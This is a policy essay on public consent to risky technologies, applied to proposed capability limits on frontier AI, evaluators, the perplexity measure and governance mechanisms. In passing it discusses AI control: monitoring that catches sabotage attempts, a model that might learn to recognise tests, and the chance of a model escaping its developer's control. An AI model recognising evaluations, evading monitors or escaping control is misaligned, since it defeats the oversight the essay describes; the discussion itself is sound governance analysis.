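Researchers at Harvard planned to fly a balloon over Kiruna in northern Sweden in June 2021 as a first step in SCoPEx, a project to study solar geoengineering with particles in the upper atmosphere. The flight would have tested equipment without releasing any particles, so it would have posed about the same danger to people below as any other balloon.

The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected anyway. According to Oksanen's *Dimming the midnight sun* (2023), the council took a public stand after finding out about the flight. It warned in its *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* that the technology itself carried "risks of catastrophic consequences". The council had no legal veto, but the researchers needed the Swedish Space Corporation to launch the balloon. In March the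 corporation called off the flight in agreement with Harvard, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *SEAS Sun-Blocking Test Flight Postponed* (2021). Harvard ended the project in 2024.

This refusal is closer than the others to a refusal of frontier AI, since the council objected to a nearly harmless early step because of where it might lead. A training run can be similarly harmless, as most of the danger comes from what people later do with the model or what the model later does. In *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard* (2021), the Saami Council said there was no acceptable reason to carry out the experiment "in Sweden or elsewhere". It could not enforce this position elsewhere, and private companies have since pursued similar technology.

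In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began spraying fine sea-salt particles from the deck of a retired aircraft carrier in Alameda, California. They wanted to learn whether such particles could brighten clouds so they reflect more sunlight. City officials learned of the work from the press and ordered a halt. Specialists hired by the city found no measurable health risk to residents, but in June the council unanimously refused to let the experiment resume.

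Alameda's refusal is evidence of what the council valued, and little evidence of whether its members understood the risk. The specialists had assessed the health effects of salt spray, but the council also cared that the researchers had started without telling the city. A city can accept that an experiment is safe and still refuse it because the researchers did not ask first. The refusal therefore doesn't prove that lay people ignore technical evidence.

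### Data centres on the ballot

Voters have recently used this kind of local power over the data centres where developers train and run frontier AI models. In spring 2026 Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) listed at least five local measures in four states. On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 such measures, by CNBC's count, and the industry lost nearly all of them.

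Some measures ban data centres and others give residents a say over each project. Monterey Park, a city of 60,000 near Los Angeles, voted on a permanent ban in June, and early results suggested it would pass easily (Baustin, 2026). A ballot measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, would require voters to approve any development costing more than $450 million on part of a former car factory site. A developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre there (Ballotpedia, 2026).

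Opponents mostly cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution, and politicians argued about the same things. When Maine's governor vetoed a temporary halt to construction, she conceded that the effects of large data centres "on the environment and on electricity rates" could justify one (MultiState, 2026).

These votes are weak evidence about how much catastrophic risk people would accept, because that question was not on any ballot. People who use a chatbot every day may vote against a data centre because they expect it to raise their electricity bills, while people who fear that AI will escape human control may vote for one because it will pay for the school and they expect the models to exist either way. Some voters probably did want to slow AI down, since most Americans tell pollsters that it is moving too fast, but we can't distinguish them in the vote totals from people worried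 about their wells. Researchers could ask the same voters whether they would accept a data centre that used little water and paid for its own power. Those who still refused might be objecting to AI itself.

### A place, a permit and a community

Refusal worked in these cases when three conditions were met. The technology needed a particular place, such as a laboratory in Cambridge or bedrock in Östhammar. It could not go ahead there without somebody's permission, or at least cooperation. And a defined community could accept or refuse the technology, which also avoided the stalemate that would follow if every individual had a veto.

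Data centres provide the first two. A campus that the company Vantage planned in Wisconsin for OpenAI and Oracle would cover 670 acres and need about 3.5 gigawatts of electricity, so nobody could build it unnoticed. Its builders also need planning permission and a connection to the power grid. But the permit covers the building and, like an environmental review, usually deals with noise and water, not what the models inside can do.

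Local voters match the people at risk less closely for frontier AI than they did for the mosquitoes in Key Haven, where the voters were roughly the people the mosquitoes would affect. Janesville's voters are the most exposed to a data centre's noise, but they are no more exposed than anyone else to a cyberattack by a model trained there. A hospital patient in Kenya faces that risk too but cannot vote in Wisconsin.

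Cambridge had a similar mismatch. When reporters asked Harvard's biohazards chairman about the city's safety, he replied that if an organism escaped "we might as well be talking about the world". The city still regulated the research, and its rules protected outsiders as well as residents. A town might try to do the same for AI by allowing a data centre only if independent testers examined every frontier model trained there. The town would need expert advice, as Cambridge's board did, and legal authority over computing, which few towns clearly have. The developer could also train the model at several sites or choose a town with weaker requirements.

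### Whether refusal only moves the risk

Barbara Ackermann, a Cambridge councillor, thought a ban on recombinant DNA would be pointless, because scientists would just "do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby suburb. Some of the work did move. The Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert feared that Cambridge's rules would delay him, so he took important experiments to Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre. In California, Genentech set up in an industrial city partly because it expected demands for regulation elsewhere.

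Strict rules did not always drive companies away. Scheffler describes how the Genetics Institute, a biotechnology company, tried to open a laboratory in Somerville, next to Cambridge. Somerville had no rules on recombinant DNA, and its officials would not issue a permit after 200 residents turned out to question the plan. The company went to Boston and then, in 1982, to Cambridge. Another company, Biogen, had already chosen Cambridge, partly because the political battle there was over and it knew what the city would require. Today 130 biotechnology companies hold permits in Cambridge, and by 2024 about 90 communities in Greater Boston had passed their own rules. Companies may prefer a place with clear conditions to one where residents could still refuse everything.

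It matters less that a refused project can move elsewhere when its harm is local. If Storuman refuses nuclear waste and Östhammar takes it, Storuman is safer and Östhammar has agreed to the risk. A frontier AI model can harm people far from where it was built. If Janesville turns away a data centre and the developer builds it in Texas or abroad, Janesville's water is safe, but its residents are as exposed to the resulting model as before.

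Many refusals together could have a larger effect. Protests at one drilling site after another forced Sweden's nuclear industry to change its whole approach, and Sandman argues that decades of blocked waste sites in the United States pushed companies to produce less hazardous waste. Levy (2026) writes in *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* that opposition to data centres has already disrupted the plans of the world's richest companies. If such opposition makes computing power scarce enough, developers may have to train fewer or smaller models.

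Refusing data centres would slow AI without distinguishing between dangerous and harmless uses. A shortage of data centres affects a hospital's records system as well as a frontier training run, and the richest developers can outbid everyone else for the computers that remain. For the public to refuse a dangerous model, its training run or release would have to require a permit, and the community deciding on that permit would have to include the people the model puts at risk.

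## The four mechanisms applied to a frontier AI decision

On 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, asked AI labs to agree on limits to how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human ability. A developer could build models beyond a limit only after showing that its safeguards were good enough. Nobody would issue a formal permit, but somebody would have to decide whether the developer had met this condition, and people exposed to the risks could take part in that decision.

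### The proposed limit on capability

The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not specify this limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

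OpenAI's leaders have left this question to the public before. In a 2023 OpenAI post that The Decoder attributes to them, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever argued that people everywhere should democratically choose the limits that AI must stay within. They admitted that they did not yet know how to design a process for this.

Altman and Brockman favour perplexity for measuring how close a model is to a limit, and call it their "closest approximation of model IQ". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and a lower score is better. If the model gives the pieces that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A model that always gives the right piece a probability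 of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options, and a model that always gives it one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Developers measure loss after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Pachocki thinks most other methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. He wants developers to stop at a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI to some concrete standard.

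### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Developers could also game the measure. A limit on pretraining would also push them to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

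The measure can miss large gains in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) explains in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. A limit just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed most of what OpenAI released until late 2025.

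Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the gap using models anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as among the best downloadable models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading developers' models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

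*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, describes how a developer might cheat by training a model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to words that occur in real text, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss a subtler one. The forecasters also expect developers to keep discovering better training methods while the limit holds. A developer could use all of them at once when the limit loosened, and thieves could pass them to a rival in the meantime. The forecasters still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain time and the labs could improve it later.

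This dispute is for specialists, but it affects what the public would be agreeing to. People who accepted a perplexity limit thinking it would hold AI at its present level would be mistaken. They could protect themselves better by saying which harms they want the limit to prevent and letting specialists find measures that track those harms.

### How large the risk is and how much is acceptable

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how risk managers in other industries treat risk analysis and risk evaluation as separate tasks. Risk analysis estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk evaluation compares that estimate with criteria for acceptable risk, which an organisation is supposed to write down at the start.

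Suppose evaluators conclude that a model past the limit has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of escaping its developer's control, and that it would probably make some new medicines available two years earlier. (These numbers are invented.) Engineers can try to narrow the range. But they have no special authority on whether getting the medicines two years earlier justifies the risk, or on whether to base the decision on the top or the bottom of the range. The people who would take the medicines or be harmed by an escape have at least as good a claim to answer those questions.

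Altman and Brockman's condition combines the two tasks. A developer can show how often its monitoring catches a misbehaving model, but whether that rate is good enough depends on how much risk people will accept. If the developer also decides what is good enough, it makes a decision that belongs to the public while appearing to make only a technical one.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a warning that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This reason for wanting limits would remain even if every safety test succeeded. Engineers cannot measure how much control people want to keep or what they would give up to keep it.

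### Putting the decision through each mechanism

Suppose the labs have agreed on a first limit. A developer announces that its monitoring now meets the standard and that it wants to train a model beyond the limit.

**Community consent.** Under the medical research model, the developer would first identify the community at risk, which here is most of the world. It cannot ask everyone, so it would have to approach leaders, in practice national governments. Giving each government a veto would let any one of them stop the project, even for reasons unrelated to its people's safety. Without vetoes, the process would only be a consultation. A review board with the power to refuse would be more practical, and it could attach conditions. An obvious one, after the Havasupai case, is that permission should cover only the stated purpose. The board could also set an expiry date, so that the developer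 had to return with new evidence.

**Impact statement.** The developer would publish a draft impact statement before starting the training run. The draft would describe the abilities the developer expected the model to have and compare the plan with alternatives, such as waiting six months, or training the model but not releasing it to customers. Anyone could comment, including people in Kenya and Indonesia if the law followed the Espoo Convention, and the developer would have to answer serious criticism. Under rules like the American ones, the developer could then go ahead even if critics still objected, but they would have evidence to use against it in court, in parliament or in the newspapers.

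**Citizens' assembly.** Organisers would draw members by lottery and have them question evaluators, developers and critics. Members would be well placed to say what benefits would justify passing the limit and what proof they would want first. But they could not settle whether this developer's monitoring works, and they would need more time than a developer is likely to wait. The French convention took almost nine months from its first weekend to its vote. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) that Google DeepMind released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. At that rate, it would release about 22 models in nine months.

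AI tools could shorten the work. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) suggests they could let tens of thousands of people deliberate together, and translate and explain documents for them during the process. But if officials use an AI system to process 50,000 responses in two days, people have no time to reconsider their views after hearing other people's. Summaries also tend to lose unusual opinions. A worry that 200 people out of 10,000 raise about one neighbourhood may end up in a general category such as "community impact", even though, with a dangerous technology, those 200 may be the people most exposed to it.

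**A proxy for future people.** An official with a permanent staff could answer within weeks. She would ask which consequences later generations could reverse. A developer can delete a model it has kept private, but it cannot recall one that anyone can copy, or erase researchers' knowledge of how they trained it. So she might accept training a model in a secure facility but oppose publishing it. Altman and Brockman describe limits that loosen over time, so she would also ask for a way to tighten them.

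| | Community consent | Impact statement | Citizens' assembly | Proxy for future people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is reached | Leaders and a review board, but few exposed people directly | Anyone who reads it and comments, often organised groups | Perhaps 40 to 175 residents for each assembly | Nobody directly, since the people concerned are not yet born |
| Time needed | Weeks for a board; years to approach many communities | 3.5 years for the median US statement of 2010–18 | About nine months in France | Weeks, once the office exists |
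| Access to secret information | Board members can read it in confidence | Officials can read it, but the public version omits it | Little, unless members get security clearance | Possible, if the law allows it |
| Who checks the facts | The board and an independent monitoring committee | The agency, outside critics and the courts | Experts whom the organisers invite | The proxy's own staff |
| Binding force | A refusal by the board stops the project within its authority | Courts can demand a better statement, but not a different decision | Usually a reply, unless a law or promise requires more | Usually advice, and at most a delay |
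| Effect on rivals abroad | None, unless their governments join | None directly, though it shows them how far the developer has got | Might reassure them, if they trust it | None |

The more people a mechanism includes, the less they can learn about a particular model and the longer they take to decide. A board or a proxy could read the secret test results and answer within weeks, but almost nobody exposed to the risk would have taken part. Neither type of mechanism can judge a training run well alone, so it would be better to use the slower, broader mechanisms to write a rule before any developer reaches the limit, and the faster ones to apply it.

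### What a standing rule could settle in advance

The June executive order allows the US government up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer shares it with other partners. That is far too short for a public debate about acceptable risk, but it may be long enough for specialists to check a model against existing conditions. The bigger problem is that the 30 days come after the developer has trained the model and may be using it internally. Conditions on passing a capability limit would have to apply before the training run.

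Several parts of the decision don't depend on the details of a particular model, so an assembly or a parliament could settle them in advance:

- who has to prove what
- which events stop a training run at once
- which uses justify more risk than others
- how long a permission lasts before the developer must apply again
- who pays if the developer turns out to be wrong

A rule of this kind has to work even when companies try to get round it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) examine a different limit, on the computing power that AI companies may use to make models more capable. They want a definition that would really slow progress, that companies could not escape by relabelling their work, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than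 miss work that speeds AI up. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but it would leave the company less computing power for safety research.

Rules can also go out of date. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that lawmakers in America, Europe and China had largely assumed that larger pretraining runs were the way to more capable AI, just as developers were turning to other methods. A perplexity limit could become outdated in the same way. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by fixing the level of protection in the rule and letting a technical body change the measure, as long as it did not lower that level.

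An assembly cannot decide in advance what to do about an AI ability nobody has imagined. The scientists at Asilomar and the residents' board in Cambridge prepared for accidents but overlooked bioterrorism. Standing rules therefore need a procedure for reopening them. For example, evaluators who found a new kind of danger could have the power to suspend permissions until an assembly or parliament had considered the danger.

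### Evaluators inside the companies

Any such rule depends on knowing what happens inside a developer. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work with the same access as an employee. In October, Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR now had this access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the evaluators' reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations. These organisations publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information or ask for a delay.

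These evaluators could supply facts that no assembly or member of the public could get. They can see a model before release, talk to the staff who trained it, and compare what the company publishes with what it knows. They could also publish findings, such as whether a developer's monitoring meets the assembly's condition, without revealing the details a criminal would want.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power, however. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR's staff work for a nonprofit that has access only at the company's invitation, and they can publish criticism but cannot stop a training run. Landemore and Tang's objection to evaluators engaged by the labs would be much weaker if a government appointed the evaluators and the public helped set the thresholds they apply.

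The White House has chosen a looser arrangement. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models: monitoring during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board of directors. This structure is sensible for finding faults, but it creates no legal duty, and the board committee is part of the company.

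### Elections, expertise and secrecy

Defenders of the present system can argue that the public is already represented by presidents and members of parliament, whom voters choose and can dismiss. Voters could not dismiss the members of a 150-person assembly, even if it allowed a model that caused a disaster. This is a good reason not to give an assembly the final decision, but a much weaker defence of the present system. Altman and Brockman addressed their proposal to other labs, and an agreement among companies would not go through any legislature. American voters cannot hold officials to account for a testing framework that the public is not allowed to read, and foreigners have no vote at all. An elected legislature could keep the final decision accountable to its voters by commissioning the assembly and then voting openly on its proposals.

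Experts will judge the technical question better than people who have studied AI for a few weekends, and another critic might argue that they should therefore make the decision. But Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. If so, experts cannot tell the public what a model just past the limit will be able to do. They can design tests and stopping rules, but how much uncertainty to accept is again a judgement about values. Experts may also work for the developers or hope to, which gives them an interest in the answer.

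Secrecy is harder to deal with. Developers cannot publish instructions for an attack to show how dangerous a model is, so an assembly may have to decide without seeing the most important evidence. But members need to know whether the model would let a person with little training do something that now takes a specialist team, and an evaluator can tell them that without revealing the instructions. They would still have to trust the evaluator. It would help to have two independent teams examine the same evidence, and to let a few members obtain clearance and tell the others whether the public summary was fair.

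Some company secrets protect only the business. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but he published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic published its own figures 12 days later. A law requiring every developer to publish such figures would reduce the disadvantage of publishing first.

### Losing to a country that does not wait

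The hardest objection is that a country that stops to consult its people may lose the lead to one that doesn't. If the rival then trains a more dangerous model with fewer safeguards, the cautious country's citizens bear a larger risk than before and have less influence over it, so a democratic refusal would not have protected anyone.

The strength of this objection depends on what the procedure delays. An assembly that writes a rule while developers are still below the limit delays nothing. Checking a model against the rule might take weeks. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI's September pause in training and testing its most capable models came "at a real competitive cost", yet OpenAI is still one of the leading developers. The objection is stronger against a limit that holds for years, because developers in the cautious country would go on discovering methods they could not use, as Larsen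 and colleagues warn, and a spy could carry those methods to a country that would use them. So a long pause in one country would need much better security, and probably an agreement with the rival.

American companies also use the foreign race to resist rules at home. Landemore and Tang describe two linked races, one between companies and one between governments, and argue that ending the race between governments would remove companies' main argument against binding rules. That is plausible, but only once the governments have agreed. Until then, foreign competition remains a good reason to keep any unilateral delay short and to seek other countries' agreement early. It does not justify excluding people from deciding what their own country should propose to its rivals.

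### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Even within one country, developers may not be free to agree on a limit. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they allege that the companies' leaders agreed on 12 September to slow AI development, which would give subscribers less for their money. They also cite a statement, signed in July by senior employees of several labs, that called on the government to support a global slowdown. Publicly supporting the same idea does not by itself prove an illegal agreement.

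The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself for safety. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety. The subscribers are suing as customers, but people who never use a chatbot have a similar complaint, because a private deal gives them no part in setting the limit either.

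The suit could directly affect Altman and Brockman's proposal, since they want labs to agree on shared limits. Kaplan says that in Pachocki's version, labs would "individually" use the measure and each adopt the common limits. That might look less like an agreement between competitors, but a court would probably care more about what the companies did than how they described it. Amodei had asked for the government to mediate talks between the labs or "at least enable" them. Altman thought safety work need not wait for an antitrust exemption. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

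A limit set by law would largely avoid this problem. Companies that obey the same statute are not conspiring, and a legislature could listen to customers, patients and workers as well as the labs. The antitrust suit therefore gives developers a practical reason to want a public decision.

### One combination

The mechanisms could share the work in the following way:

1. **An assembly sets the acceptable risk.** A legislature commissions two or three assemblies on the same question, so that it can see whether they agree, and promises a vote on the result. The members decide what harms the limit is for and what a developer must prove before passing it. They might, for instance, require monitoring to catch 99 of every 100 attempts at sabotage that evaluators secretly arrange.
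2. **Developers disclose.** A developer that wants to pass the limit publishes its plan before the training run, with the alternatives and the expected benefits. It has a fixed period to answer comments, including those from abroad and from a proxy for future people.
3. **Evaluators verify.** Evaluators whom the regulator appoints and pays test the developer's evidence. They publish their finding and give the secret details to the regulator.
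4. **A regulator enforces.** It permits the run, refuses it or attaches conditions, and must give reasons that a court can review. It can also stop a run later if the facts change.

Writing the first rule might take a year. After that, each application could take a few weeks or months. Developers could still release most models without applying, because those models would not exceed a new limit. The arrangement combines medical ethics boards' power to refuse with the comparison of alternatives used in impact statements. It gives exposed people a say over the standard without requiring them to inspect a model.

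Every stage could fail. The assembly might hear from the wrong experts, and evaluators might misread the assembly's condition or design a test that a model learns to recognise. But a legislature can convene another assembly, and a regulator can replace its evaluators. A failure by the regulator would be the most serious, because if it cannot stop a developer, the other three stages only produce advice.

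No existing regulator could do the job well. The White House's framework is voluntary. The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but a company could still train that model in the United States and use it there. Even a regulator with full power over training in its own country would leave citizens exposed to models from other countries. A government that feared losing the AI race could also order its regulator to approve a model that failed the assembly's test. If overriding the regulator required a public vote in the legislature, voters would at least see the decision.

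### The Manchester Compact

On the same day as Altman and Brockman's post, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". Britain will seek the agreement during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and he warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction.

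The compact would address the problem that a national regulator cannot. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so each could learn whether the other would accept similar rules. Two of the compact's subjects, disclosure and independent checks, match stages of the combination above. If governments agreed on what developers must disclose and let the same evaluators work in several countries, a government considering whether to slow down would have better evidence about its rivals.

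The compact is weaker on enforcement. G20 leaders normally act by consensus and their declarations are not legally binding, so the compact would need national laws to enforce it. Britain may be slow to pass its own. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. The compact would also represent people through their governments. Indonesia has a seat at the G20, but Kenya takes part only through the African Union.

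The four subjects in the announcement do not include who should decide how much risk is acceptable. "Human control" could mean control by a company's leaders, by a president or by the public, so governments could sign the compact with very different meanings in mind. Before the negotiations finish, Britain could ask an assembly who should decide. An assembly that began in January 2027 and took as long as the French convention would report by early October. Its members could say what evidence of control they would want before any developer passed a capability limit, and British negotiators could then ask other governments to accept those conditions or propose their own.
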